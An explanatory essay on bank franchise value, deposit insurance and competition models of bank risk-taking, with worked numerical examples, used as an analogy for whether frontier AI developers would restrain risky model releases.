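# Bank franchise value and risk-taking as an analogy for restraint by AI developers

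## Why a bank may gamble, and why AI developers are compared with banks

Franchise value is the present value of the profits a firm expects if it stays in business, and it disappears if the firm is closed. Banking economists also call it charter value, after the charter, or official permission, that a bank needs to operate. Since the 1980s, many of them have argued that franchise value makes banks careful, because owners who expect years of good profits have something to lose by lending recklessly. Under this competition-fragility view, competition is dangerous because it reduces those profits. Under the competition-stability view, competition makes banks less likely to fail, chiefly because cheaper loans make borrowers safer. Economists have studied decades of data without settling which view is right.

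A similar question now arises about frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer with a valuable business to protect might delay releasing a model until it has tested it properly. To judge whether the banking argument supports that hope, we need to understand how the argument works, starting with why a bank would want to gamble.

### Who pays when the loans go bad

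A bank borrows from depositors, who can ask for their money back at short notice, and lends most of that money out for longer. The owners also put in some of their own money, called the bank's capital, which absorbs the first losses. Suppose a bank's owners put in 10, depositors put in 90, and the bank lends out all 100 for a year. At the end of the year, it will owe the depositors 93, including interest. It can make safe loans, which are certain to repay 105, or risky loans, which are equally likely to repay 125 or 75.

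| | Loans repay | Depositors get | Owners keep | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe loans | 105 | 93 | 12 | 0 |
| Risky loans, good year | 125 | 93 | 32 | 0 |
| Risky loans, bad year | 75 | 93 | 0 | 18 |
| Risky loans, average | 100 | 93 | 16 | 9 |

The risky loans repay 5 less on average, but owners who look only at this year should still choose them because their own average take rises from 12 to 16. Limited liability, the rule that owners can lose no more than they invested in a firm, means that in a bad year they receive nothing but do not have to cover the shortfall of 18. Deposit insurance, a public guarantee that repays depositors if their bank fails, shifts that shortfall to the insurer. The insurer loses 9 on average, of which 4 goes to the owners and 5 is lost because the risky loans repay less.

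Limited liability alone would not produce this result, at least if depositors could see what the bank was doing. Uninsured depositors with an even chance of getting back only 75 would want a promise of 111 in the good year, so that they could expect 93 on average. The risky loans would then earn the owners an average of only 7, less than the safe loans. An insurer could have the same effect by charging the owners 9 for holding the risky loans and nothing for the safe ones. The problem arises when the premium is flat, meaning that it does not rise with the bank's risk. (The table sets the premium at zero, but any other flat premium would reduce the owners' take equally under both choices.) Moral hazard is economists' general term for taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model* (Suarez, 1994) starts from one-period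 models in which a competitive bank with flat-rate insurance borrows as much, and lends as riskily, as the regulator permits.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, no longer charges flat premiums. It calculates them with formulas that combine financial and risk measures (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). This should weaken the incentive in the table but not remove it, since a bank will usually know more about its own loans than any formula can capture.

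### What a bank has to lose

The United States has had federal deposit insurance since 1933, but bank failures surged only half a century later. Suarez counts fewer than two failures a year in the 1970s and roughly 130 a year between 1982 and 1991. If insured banks had a reason to gamble all along, something presumably restrained them before the 1980s. Direct limits on what banks could do were part of the restraint. Franchise value may also have contributed, but the table omits it because it covers only one year.

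Suppose investors can earn 5 percent elsewhere. Owners who put in 10 then need 10.5 back at the end of the year. If the bank makes safe loans, they get 12, a surplus of 1.5. Received every year indefinitely and discounted at 5 percent, that surplus is worth 30, which is the bank's franchise value. The owners lose it if the loans go bad and the supervisor closes the bank. Gambling would gain them an extra 4 this year but carries an even chance of losing the 30, an expected loss of 15, so they should make the safe loans.

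Suppose rival banks bid for the same depositors until the bank has to pay them 94.2 at the end of the year instead of 93. The surplus shrinks to 0.3 a year and the franchise value to 6, so the expected loss from gambling is 3. The gain from gambling is now 4.6, so the owners should gamble, even though the available loans have not changed. Formal models generalize this calculation, and Michael Keeley's 1990 study of American banks is the best-known early attempt to test it.

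Much of the surplus comes from market power, the ability to keep prices above cost because rivals are few or customers do not easily switch. For decades, American law created much of this market power. Restrictions on branching and entry kept competitors out of a bank's territory, and ceilings on deposit rates stopped banks from bidding against one another for deposits, which ruins the franchise in the example. Suarez adds sources that do not depend on the law: a good location, a reputation, private knowledge about borrowers, and the inconvenience to customers of moving their accounts.

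The fullest list of the sources of charter value covers savings and loan associations, or thrifts, the mortgage lenders whose deposits a separate federal fund insured. *FSLIC Forbearances to Stockholders and the Value of Savings and Loan Shares* (Thomson, 1987) divides a thrift's charter value into five parts. The first is the lower cost of serving long-standing customers. The second is expertise in a particular part of the market, which brings future business that other lenders cannot easily take. The third is monopoly profit from legal limits on competition. The fourth is the ability to borrow at subsidized rates from the Federal Home Loan Bank Board. The fifth is the deposit guarantee, which is worth something to the owners whenever the insurer charges too little for it or lets an insolvent thrift stay open.

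The part of franchise value that comes from the deposit guarantee is awkward for the theory. At the end of March 1985, about a month before regulators closed Beverly Hills Savings and Loan in California, its books showed liabilities exceeding assets by $58 million, yet the stock market valued its shares at $19 million. Thomson explains that the shares were an option on future earnings, which existed only because regulators had not yet closed the thrift. Owners in that position lose the chance to keep betting with the insurer's money if the thrift is closed, which gives them little reason to be cautious. Across 43 thrifts between early 1984 and mid-1986, Thomson estimated that charter value made up between 10 and 35 percent of share value, depending on the quarter, and the pattern of the estimates suggested that the guarantee accounted for a good part of it. The exact percentages deserve little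 weight, because in five of the ten quarters the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A high franchise value is therefore reassuring only to the extent that it comes from business the owners could keep by being prudent.

### The developer's version of the choice

A frontier developer with a newly trained model can release it now or test it for longer. Releasing it brings in customers and revenue and may put the company ahead of its rivals. Further testing makes the developer more likely to find and fix flaws that could do serious damage, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The report also notes that many of the potential harms fall on third parties. For instance, the victim of a fake intimate image may never have been a customer of the company whose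 model produced it.

Below, "outside harm" means a loss of this kind, which falls on people other than the firm's owners and is not charged to the firm. These outsiders are in roughly the same position as the deposit insurer in the table, because they bear the losses if the gamble fails while the owners keep the gains if it succeeds. Unlike the insurer, they never agreed to provide cover and receive no premium for it.

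People who study AI risk disagree about what developers will do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, quotes anonymous comments from its participants. One participant expects market forces to push firms into releasing models even when they understand internally that outsized harm is probable. Another comment is that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. These are individual opinions, not survey results, but the second amounts to a franchise-value argument.

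The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, probably has the most authoritative treatment of developers' incentives. The experts argue that because training a leading model is very expensive (an estimated $40 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model) while answering one more query costs a few cents, the leader can capture most of the customers quickly and the runner-up may be left with little. A developer that could take the lead by cutting corners on testing therefore has a strong reason to do so. The experts cite cases from other industries, including early commercial airlines that skimped on safety procedures when margins were thin.

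They add, however, that over the longer run releasing a risky model could damage users' trust and the company's reputation, which might create stronger incentives for safety than the short-term pressure suggests. Their third point is that if important parts of society come to depend on a few AI companies, those companies may expect governments to save them and take excessive risks as a result. Economists call this expectation an implicit guarantee, and the University of Bath's *If the AI bubble does burst* draws a direct parallel with the bank bailouts. The experts concede that evidence on whether protected firms take more risk is mixed, and that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking.

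Each of these three points has a counterpart in banking. The competition-fragility view predicts that thin margins lead to corner-cutting, reputation is part of franchise value, and the expectation of rescue creates moral hazard. The experts do not weigh these points against one another in a single calculation, as the banking models do when they compare the gain from a gamble with the franchise value the owners might lose.

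### How far the comparison has gone

Most writers who compare AI developers with banks are interested in bank regulation. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, maps six mechanisms from Basel III, the international banking rules agreed after the 2008 crisis, onto frontier AI. Basel III makes a bank hold more capital as its assets become riskier, and Mehta would similarly have safeguards tighten automatically as a developer's computing power and capabilities grow. Peter Chatwell, who used to work in banking, has proposed capital requirements for AI labs. He recalls regulators writing capital rules because unconstrained competition had led to excessive risk-taking, and sees the same happening among the leading labs.

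In Lawfare, Benjamin Gil Friedman describes a scheme for AI developers modeled on deposit insurance. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay the damages, the others would jointly cover the rest. Each would contribute in proportion to its riskiness, estimated with a formula like the FDIC's. The scheme addresses moral hazard by charging developers more for taking more risk. The proposal offers little evidence about whether a developer's own future profits would make it careful without such a scheme.

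Economists who write about competition among AI developers come closer to that question, though without using the bank model. Vipra and Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) suggests that a monopoly might be better than breakneck competition, because society would have more time to understand and regulate the technology. But the monopolist they have in mind is already responsible, whereas the franchise-value argument is meant to explain why a monopolist would behave responsibly out of self-interest.

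*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Adding firms makes the race riskier, because each one shifts resources toward speed. This resembles the competition-fragility view of banking, but a prudent bank can usually expect to keep its franchise when a reckless competitor fails, whereas in the AGI model a catastrophe hits every firm, whichever one caused it. Because staying out would not protect them, firms may keep racing even when the expected value of reaching AGI is negative (UChicago Harris, 2026).

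In the AI literature, the closest argument to the franchise-value one is in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Trout starts from the common worry that a firm may be judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages a court would award and so is not deterred by them. Drawing on work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric on firms that pollute, Trout adds that the owners of an insolvent firm lose its future profits as well as its current assets, which the simplest account leaves out. This gives them what Trout calls a survival motive, which is the same idea as franchise value.

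In Evans and Gilpatric's model, the survival motive can raise or lower the care a firm takes, depending on what is most likely to make it fail. If the main danger is a ruinous damages bill, owners may take even more care than would be efficient. If the main danger is poor profits, spending on safety makes failure more likely, and care falls below the level that the judgment-proof problem alone would produce. Trout thinks poor profits are the main danger for most AI start-ups. Many of them lose money heavily and need to keep growing to satisfy investors, so falling behind competitors probably worries their owners more than a rare and uncertain catastrophe. This is an informed judgment rather than a measurement, and it applies less obviously to a company like Google, which has large profits from other businesses.

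No published work appears to apply the bank franchise-value model itself to AI developers. Applying it to them therefore means combining a model from banking with facts about developers from other sources, and any support the model has from data on banks does not carry over. The assumption about failure in particular needs reworking. In the standard bank model, a failed bank is closed and its owners lose the whole franchise. No comparable rule shuts down a developer whose AI model does serious harm to outsiders, so how much of its franchise value the developer would lose is an open question.

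## The view that market power makes banks careful

Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, objected that the standard one-year theory of insured banks leaves out the valuable charter that owners lose if the bank becomes insolvent. When the charter is included, extra risk makes the insurer's guarantee worth more to the owners but lowers their chance of keeping the charter into the next year.

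Which effect is stronger depends on how much the bank has to lose. As Hughes, Mester and Moon summarize the result, owners gain most from protecting the charter when the bank has valuable opportunities, and from exploiting the guarantee when it has poor ones. Marcus concluded that the best policy could be extreme caution or extreme risk. This makes sense if owners lose the same amount in a closure whether the bank falls slightly or far short of its debts, because a bank that will risk closure anyway then has little reason to take only a moderate gamble.

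### Why the failures came in the 1980s

The Cato Institute's *Judging 1991 Reform Effort* puts the average number of American bank failures at fewer than five a year from 1945 to 1980 and 114 a year from 1981 to 1989. By the same count, at least ten banks failed in each of 1975, 1976 and 1979, so Suarez's figure of fewer than two a year for the 1970s must be too low, but the jump is very large either way. Deposit insurance had existed for too long to explain the jump by itself, and a weak economy doesn't explain much of it either. Seballos and Thomson (1990) point out in *Underlying Causes of Commercial Bank Failures in the 1980s* that the decade included the longest peacetime expansion since the Second World War. More than 24 times as many banks failed during that expansion as during the long expansion of the 1960s.

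In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) proposed that growing competition reduced banks' franchise values, which then led banks to accept a higher risk of default by holding riskier assets and less capital. Keeley (1988) tested this in an earlier version with the same title, using data from 1970 to 1986 for 85 large bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks.

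Franchise value does not appear on a balance sheet, so Keeley inferred it from share prices. Furlong and Kwan (2006) describe the measure in *Sources of Bank Charter Value* as the market value of a company's shares plus the book value of its liabilities, divided by the book value of its assets. Suppose a bank's books show assets of 100 and liabilities of 94, leaving equity of 6, but investors value the shares at 9. The ratio is 1.03, and the extra 0.03 is an estimate of franchise value per unit of assets. A bank with no market power should have a ratio of about 1.

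On this measure, average franchise value fell sharply in the 1970s and had recovered only partly by the mid-1980s. According to Furlong and Kwan, Keeley also found that franchise values tended to fall when states eased limits on banks expanding within the state, but that easing limits on branching across state lines had no statistically significant effect. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) cites Keeley's study as evidence that competitive reforms, falling franchise values and rising bank failures are directly related.

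The result on expansion within states is probably the most useful, because a change in state law is unlikely to be a response to the riskiness of any one bank's loans. It is harder to establish that low franchise value leads to high risk. If a bank has already made bad loans, investors may mark down its shares before the losses reach its books, and its ratio will be low because it took risks. For instance, Furlong and Kwan find that by the middle of 1990 the shares of more than half of publicly traded bank holding companies were worth less than book equity. Many banks were failing at the time and many of the survivors were losing money, which would push down share prices regardless of competition.

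An error in the other direction is also possible. Thomson's evidence on thrifts suggests that the deposit guarantee can prop up the shares of a very risky institution, which would hide some of the relationship Keeley was looking for. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, later found that banks with high franchise value held more capital and took less portfolio risk, although the wider evidence is mixed.

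### The no-gambling condition

Hellmann and colleagues turned the argument into a model of a bank that faces the same choice every year. The bank announces a deposit rate, depositors decide where to put their money, and the bank then chooses between prudent loans and a gamble. Depositors are insured, so they care only about the rate. At the end of the year, a regulator inspects the books and closes any bank that cannot repay its depositors in full. The regulator can see how the loans turned out but cannot reliably tell beforehand which option a bank is choosing.

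The choice depends on five quantities:

- a is what prudent loans return for every 1 lent.
- g is what the gamble returns for every 1 lent if it succeeds.
- q is the probability that the gamble succeeds.
- r is what the bank owes depositors for every 1 deposited.
- d is the value today of 1 received a year from now.

The returns are gross, so a = 1.08 means the bank gets its money back plus 8 percent. The gamble pays more than prudent loans if it succeeds but less on average. If it fails, the bank cannot repay its depositors. For now, we assume the owners put in no capital of their own.

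A prudent bank earns a − r on each unit of deposits every year. Its franchise value V is the sum of those profits, with later years discounted more heavily:

V = (a − r) + d(a − r) + d²(a − r) + … = (a − r) / (1 − d)

A bank that gambles earns g − r if the gamble succeeds. If the gamble fails, the owners get nothing and, because of limited liability, owe nothing. Their expected profit this year is therefore q(g − r).

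Now suppose the owners are thinking of gambling this year and going back to prudent loans afterward. Staying prudent is worth (a − r) + dV to them. Gambling is worth q(g − r) + qdV, because they keep the franchise only if the gamble succeeds. Subtracting one from the other, they should stay prudent if

q(g − r) − (a − r) ≤ (1 − q) × d × V

This is the no-gambling condition. The left side is the extra profit a gamble is expected to bring this year. The right side is the expected loss of franchise value, which is the chance of failure multiplied by the present value of all profits from next year onward. Hellmann and colleagues reach the same inequality by comparing a bank that is always prudent with one that gambles every year until it fails.

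Suppose a = 1.08, g = 1.20, q = 0.8 and d = 0.9, and a failed gamble returns 0.5. The gamble then returns 1.06 on average, 0.02 less than prudent loans.

| Deposit rate r | Prudent profit | Expected profit from gamble | Gain from gambling | Franchise value | Expected loss of franchise value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0.060 | 0.144 | 0.084 | 0.60 | 0.108 |
| 1.032 | 0.048 | 0.134 | 0.086 | 0.48 | 0.086 |
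| 1.05 | 0.030 | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.30 | 0.054 |

At a deposit rate of 1.02, the expected loss is larger than the gain and the bank is prudent. At 1.05 the gain is larger and it gambles. The switch comes at 1.032, where the two are equal. Bizzotto (2016), in *Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000)*, a set of lecture notes on the model, rearranges the condition so that it gives this critical rate directly:

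r ≤ (1 − d)(a − qg) / (1 − q) + d × a

A higher deposit rate changes both sides of the condition, and both changes make gambling more attractive. Raising r by 0.01 adds 0.002 to the gain from gambling, because the insurer sometimes pays the additional interest. It also reduces the expected loss by 0.018, because it cuts the bank's prudent profit in every future year. So in this example, 90% of the added incentive to gamble comes from lower franchise value.

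### Slow erosion and sudden failures

The bank keeps making prudent loans as the rate rises from 1.02 to 1.03, but stops entirely just above 1.032. Suarez found a similar all-or-nothing switch in a more general model. Small changes in competition or regulation can therefore accumulate with no visible effect and then turn a safe bank into a risky one. Marcus and Keeley took the value of the charter as given, whereas Suarez derives it from the bank's own decisions about deposits, capital and risk, allowing for the chance that those decisions lead to its closure.

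This might explain why franchise values fell in the 1970s but bank failures did not surge until the 1980s. Real banks differ, so they would probably reach their thresholds at different times, making the change across a whole banking system less abrupt.

In the extreme case of perfect competition, banks in Suarez's model expect no surplus profits and have no franchise value, so the threat of closure has no effect on them. The one-year theory that Marcus criticized is then correct.

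Suarez shows that a high risk-free interest rate, like competition, can push a bank across the threshold, because owners then place less weight on future profits. In the example above, lowering d from 0.9 to 0.85 reduces the critical deposit rate from 1.032 to 1.008, so a bank paying 1.02 would start to gamble. The example ignores the fact that loans normally earn more when interest rates are high. Real interest rates in the United States rose sharply in the 1980s.

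Better opportunities to gamble have a similar effect. Suppose deregulation lets the bank enter a new line of business that returns 1.25 with probability 0.8 and 0.3 otherwise. The average return is still 1.06, but the critical rate falls to 1.012. A bank paying depositors 1.02 would now gamble, even though competition for deposits has not increased.

It is difficult to say how much of the trouble competition itself caused, because reforms that increased competition often relaxed the rules on lending as well. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *A Case for Reforming Federal Deposit Insurance* criticizes Congress and the regulators for loosening their control over banks in the 1980s without reforming deposit insurance. Hellmann and colleagues describe something similar in East Asia before the crises of 1997, when governments let in foreign banks, lifted limits on real estate lending and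 allowed new kinds of trading, while supervision often got worse. In Thailand, for example, the central bank and government lost many of their most talented people to better-paid private jobs. A supporter of the competition-fragility view can reasonably say that lower franchise value made banks more willing to use their new freedoms, but the timing of the crises does not separate the effect of competition from the effect of looser rules.

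### Why banks bid up the deposit rate

In the model, a bank that raises its deposit rate attracts more money but earns less on each unit. How high it goes depends on the elasticity of deposits, which is the percentage by which a bank's deposits grow when it alone raises what it pays by 1 percent. If e is this elasticity, prudent banks that compete freely settle at

r = a × e / (e + 1)

In the example, an elasticity of 17 gives a deposit rate of 1.02, and an elasticity of 35 gives 1.05. As depositors become more willing to switch banks, the rate approaches 1.08, the full return on prudent loans, and franchise value shrinks toward zero. Hellmann and colleagues think liberalization mostly makes people more willing to move their savings between banks and does little to make them save more. If so, much of the bidding for deposits just moves them from one bank to another.

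Once the elasticity passes 21.5, prudent banks would settle at a rate above 1.032, so they cannot all remain prudent. Hellmann and colleagues show that the banks then gamble, and competition brings the rate to g × e / (e + 1). With an elasticity of 35, this is about 1.167. Prudent loans return only 1.08, so a prudent bank that matched its rivals' rate would lose money on every deposit.

Banks can find it worthwhile to gamble even at lower elasticities, because the no-gambling condition takes a bank's deposits as given. It ignores the possibility that a bank planning to gamble will bid for more deposits. Suppose the elasticity is 17, every other bank pays 1.02, and deposits rise linearly with the rate, so that each additional 0.01 brings in about 17 percent of the bank's original deposits. The table shows what one bank is worth to its owners, per unit of its original deposits, at different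 deposit rates. The last column assumes that the bank gambles every year until it fails.

| Rate offered | Deposits | Value if prudent | Value if gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.514 |
| 1.03 | 1.17 | 0.583 | 0.567 |
| 1.05 | 1.50 | 0.450 | 0.643 |

A prudent bank has no reason to outbid its rivals, since doing so lowers its value. But a bank that offers 1.05 and gambles is worth 0.643, compared with 0.600 if it stays prudent at 1.02. At the higher rate, each deposit earns a gambler an expected 0.12 a year, against 0.03 for a prudent bank, so the gambler gains much more from growing. Every bank has the same incentive, so the prudent outcome cannot last, even though the no-gambling condition is comfortably met at 1.02.

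This apparently happened to some extent in the savings and loan crisis. Hellmann and colleagues cite research linking the jump in American real interest rates in the 1980s to insolvent thrifts, which competed with government bonds by offering high rates on certificates of deposit. The thrifts could do this because their deposits were insured, so savers were in effect relying on the government's credit.

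Hellmann and colleagues say that their main conclusions also hold without government deposit insurance. This is probably because the bank in their model chooses its loans after it has taken deposits, so depositors cannot make their interest rate depend on that choice. Hellmann and colleagues add that countries without a formal insurance scheme have had banking crises too, and that some economists expect a bailout in a crisis whether or not a scheme exists.

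### Capital requirements cut both ways

The usual way to stop banks gambling is to make the owners put in more of their own money. Hellmann and colleagues agree that this puts owners' money at risk, which they call the capital-at-risk effect, but they argue that economists had overlooked a second effect that encourages gambling. Owners could earn more on their capital elsewhere than the bank earns on prudent loans, so requiring more of it lowers the bank's profits in every future year, and therefore its franchise value.

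Both effects appear in the example if the bank that pays 1.05 must hold 0.1 of capital for every 1 of deposits. With prudent loans, the owners' 0.1 grows to 0.108. If the bank gambles, they can expect only 0.096 back, because in the bad year whatever remains goes to the depositors. The requirement therefore reduces the gain from gambling by the difference, 0.012. But if the owners could have earned 12 percent elsewhere, tying up 0.1 in loans that pay 8 percent costs them 0.004 every year, and franchise value falls from 0.30 to 0.26.

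| | Gain from gambling | Expected loss of franchise value | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capital | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| Capital, if owners could earn 12 percent elsewhere | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Capital, if owners could earn 16 percent elsewhere | 0.078 | 0.040 | 0.038 |

A 12 percent capital requirement makes gambling slightly less attractive, but the bank still gambles. A 16 percent requirement makes gambling more attractive than it was with no capital at all. The break-even point is just under 15 percent. The fall in franchise value matters more when owners place more weight on the future, and for sufficiently farsighted owners it always outweighs the deterrent effect of having their own capital at risk.

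A large enough capital requirement will still work, partly because it makes banks less eager for deposits. If the deposit rate stayed at 1.05 and capital cost 12 percent, a bank would need 0.75 of capital for every 1 of deposits before it became prudent. At that level, the cost of capital would eliminate the bank's franchise value, and it would avoid gambling only because so much of its owners' money was at stake. In the model, banks respond to the cost by bidding less for deposits, and about 0.29 is then enough to satisfy the no-gambling condition. The requirement would have to be higher to remove the temptation to outbid rivals and then gamble.

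When every bank has to raise capital at once, the demand drives up the price of capital, which lowers franchise value again. More money also flows into lending, which reduces the return on loans. Hellmann and colleagues show that this feedback always makes capital requirements less effective, and that if it is strong enough, raising the requirement never makes banks more prudent.

How seriously to take this depends on how expensive capital is. Hellmann and colleagues argue that it must be expensive, since otherwise regulators would require plenty of it, banks would willingly comply, and moral hazard would not be so persistent. They infer this from how banks and regulators behave rather than measuring it. In the example, whether the requirement helps or hurts depends on whether capital costs 12 percent or 16 percent.

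### Capping deposit rates

If capital requirements work partly by discouraging banks from bidding for deposits, a regulator could limit the bidding directly. Hellmann and colleagues propose a ceiling on deposit rates, usually combined with a capital requirement. In the example, a ceiling of 1.032 would satisfy the no-gambling condition with no capital at all. More generally, they show that for any policy relying on capital requirements alone, some combination of a ceiling and a lower requirement leaves depositors with the same return and banks with more profit. (They no longer claim that nobody loses once the price of capital and the return on loans can change, because borrowers might then be worse off.)

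The United States capped interest rates on deposits for decades under Regulation Q. Banks that could not compete on interest competed with free toasters, advertising and new branches instead. Depositors would usually have preferred the money, and the spending used up some of the franchise value that the cap was supposed to create. Some would remain, because a bank stops spending when the next deposit costs more to attract than it is worth, and it still profits from the earlier ones. Hellmann and colleagues think this kind of competition can even be useful in a poor country where many people have no bank nearby, but they do not make that case for rich countries.

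Inflation caused more trouble because Regulation Q set its ceiling in nominal terms, and after the oil shock of 1973 the ceiling was below the inflation rate. Savers lost purchasing power by leaving their money in the bank, which encouraged them to move it into other assets. Hellmann and colleagues suggest tying the ceiling to the yield on government bonds of the same maturity, plus a fixed premium, so that it would move with inflation expectations. Savers now have many alternatives to bank deposits, such as money-market funds, so a ceiling well below market rates would probably drive many of them away.

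Their more practical proposal is a ceiling slightly above what prudent banks pay. In the table above, prudent banks pay 1.02 and a gambler would like to offer 1.05. A ceiling of 1.03 would not affect the prudent banks. A gambler held to 1.03 would be worth only 0.567, less than the 0.600 available from prudence, so no bank would want to gamble. This avoids competition through gifts such as toasters and lets the market set the rate depositors receive. It also gives the regulator some room for error, though a ceiling set too low would bring back the old problems and one set too high would not deter gambling.

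Keeping new banks out is another way to raise franchise value. Restricting entry is less efficient than a ceiling on deposit rates because, although it makes deposits less responsive to rates, each existing bank can still outbid the others and gamble. A ceiling could also fail if the profits it creates attract too many new banks. In the example, owners need a franchise value of at least 0.48 per unit of deposits to stay prudent. If starting a bank costs less than that, new banks will keep entering until franchise value is too low to keep owners prudent, and Hellmann and colleagues suggest charging a license fee to make up the difference. They also mention limiting how fast banks may grow, because gambling is most profitable for a bank that can expand quickly, but this would also hold back banks that grow because they are well run.

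### Failures that hurt people outside the bank

The no-gambling condition includes only the owners' gains and losses. *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking* (Matutes and Vives, 2000) adds the harm that a bank's failure can do to others, such as interrupted payments between banks or a loss of confidence that brings down another bank with similar loans.

In their model, two banks compete for deposits and choose how risky their investments will be. They have no capital, and the model covers a single round of decisions, so franchise value plays no part. A bank fails if its investments return less than it has promised depositors, so raising the deposit rate also raises the chance of failure. Each bank considers how a higher rate affects its own profits but ignores the harm its failure would do to others. If competition is intense and this harm is large, banks offer higher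 rates than would be best for society. Under perfect competition, rates are too high if failure harms others at all.

Better insurance only partly solves this. With flat premiums and intense competition, deposit rates are too high even if failures do no outside harm, because the insurer subsidizes risk. A premium that rises with the bank's risk removes that subsidy, and in the model it leads to lower deposit rates and fewer failures. But the premium covers what depositors would lose, so the bank still doesn't pay for the outside harm. Matutes and Vives therefore find that limits on deposits or deposit rates can be worthwhile even with properly priced insurance. If premiums are flat, or if uninsured depositors cannot see how risky a bank's investments are, regulators may also need to restrict what banks can invest in.

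This adds to the case against intense competition, but it also shows a limit of franchise value as a safeguard. Suppose the bank in the earlier example pays a deposit rate just above 1.032, so that its owners gain slightly by gambling. If its failure would also badly harm other people, society would have a strong interest in stopping the gamble, but the owners' calculation would be the same. Franchise value deters owners from causing that harm only to the extent that they would lose future profits by causing it.

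All of this theory is about competition for deposits. Matutes and Vives deliberately leave out competition for borrowers, and in the main model of Hellmann and colleagues the returns on loans don't depend on how many banks are lending. Economists who think competition makes banks safer dispute that assumption in particular, because cheaper loans may make borrowers less likely to default.

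## The view that competition makes banks safer

In the models behind the competition-fragility view, a bank directly chooses how risky its assets are. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, objected that this leaves out the borrowers, who decide what to do with the money. A bank with few rivals can charge higher interest rates, and borrowers who owe more have a stronger reason to take risks.

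De Nicolo and Boyd (2003) made an earlier version of this argument in *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*. They complained that the older theory had turned regulators and central bankers against competition and encouraged mergers as a response to banking instability. If expensive loans make borrowers riskier, those mergers may have added to the instability.

### Why expensive loans make borrowers gamble

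Suppose a firm with no money of its own borrows 100 and can choose among three projects, each of which pays nothing if it fails. The last three columns show the firm's expected profit when it owes the bank 105, 115 or 125.

| Chance of success | Pays if it succeeds | Average payoff | Profit, owing 105 | Profit, owing 115 | Profit, owing 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 190.0 | 90.25 | 80.75 | 71.25 |
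| 90% | 205 | 184.5 | 90.00 | 81.00 | 72.00 |
| 85% | 210 | 178.5 | 89.25 | 80.75 | 72.25 |

A firm that owes 105 does best with the safest project, but a firm that owes 125 does best with the riskiest one, even though that project has the lowest average payoff. Limited liability explains the switch, as it did for the bank's owners. The firm repays only if it succeeds, so a riskier project lets it avoid repaying more often, which is worth more when the debt is larger. Borrowers therefore choose riskier projects when the interest on their loans rises, which is called the risk-shifting effect. Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss had described it in 1981, but the models of competition for deposits did not include it.

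Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007), in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, write the firm's choice as a formula. Let S be what the project pays if it succeeds, p(S) the chance that it does, and R what the firm owes. Projects that pay more are less likely to succeed. The firm picks S to make p(S) × (S − R) as large as possible, which gives

S + p(S) / p′(S) = R

where p′(S), a negative number, is the rate at which the chance of success falls as S rises. Under their assumptions the left side increases with S, so a firm that owes more picks a project with a higher payoff and a lower chance of success. Higher interest also makes bankruptcy more likely for a firm that keeps its original plans, simply because it has more to repay.

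### How this reverses the prediction

To get from borrowers to banks, suppose firms can choose any project on the same scale as the three above, so that the chance of success is (295 − R) / 200. If banks together lend an amount X, borrowers will repay 135 − 30X for every 100, and depositors will want 100 + 5X. Deposit insurance is free, and banks have no capital. All projects succeed or fail together, so a bank fails whenever its borrowers do. Each bank decides how much to lend, taking its rivals' lending as given, to maximize

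chance of success × (what borrowers owe − what depositors are owed) × amount lent

These numbers are invented, but the structure is Boyd and de Nicoló's.

| Number of banks | Borrowers owe, per 100 | Bank owes depositors, per 100 | Chance that banks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119.4 | 102.6 | 12.2% |
| 2 | 114.6 | 103.4 | 9.8% |
| 5 | 109.9 | 104.2 | 7.4% |
| 20 | 106.4 | 104.8 | 5.7% |

Competition pushes up the deposit rate, as in the older theory, and the bank's margin shrinks from almost 17 to less than 2. Even so, the chance of failure falls by more than half. The monopolist knows that its high loan rate makes borrowers riskier. It charges that rate anyway because the extra interest is worth more to it than the lost safety, and the deposit insurer bears part of the cost.

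De Nicolò and Lucchetta (2009), in *Financial Intermediation, Competition, and Risk*, describe the result as the franchise-value argument applied twice. Competition lowers loan rates, which raises borrowing firms' expected profits, so the firms have more to lose and become more careful. Competition also raises deposit rates, which lowers the bank's franchise value, but in this model the bank can respond only through the loan rate, which competition pushes down. The stabilizing effect therefore outweighs the destabilizing one, at least under what they call fairly standard assumptions.

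### Adding bonds and savers

Banks also buy government bonds, which are safe and whose yield no single bank can influence. When Boyd and colleagues add bonds to the model, a bank with very few rivals may refuse to lend. The loan rate it would like to charge would push borrowers into such risky projects that it prefers to buy bonds, because it would lose the profit from its cheap deposits if bad loans made it fail. A bank that holds only bonds cannot fail. With enough competitors, all banks lend and can fail. Adding more banks still reduces this risk, but only once the number of banks is large enough. The model therefore doesn't support the claim that competition makes banks safer from any starting point.

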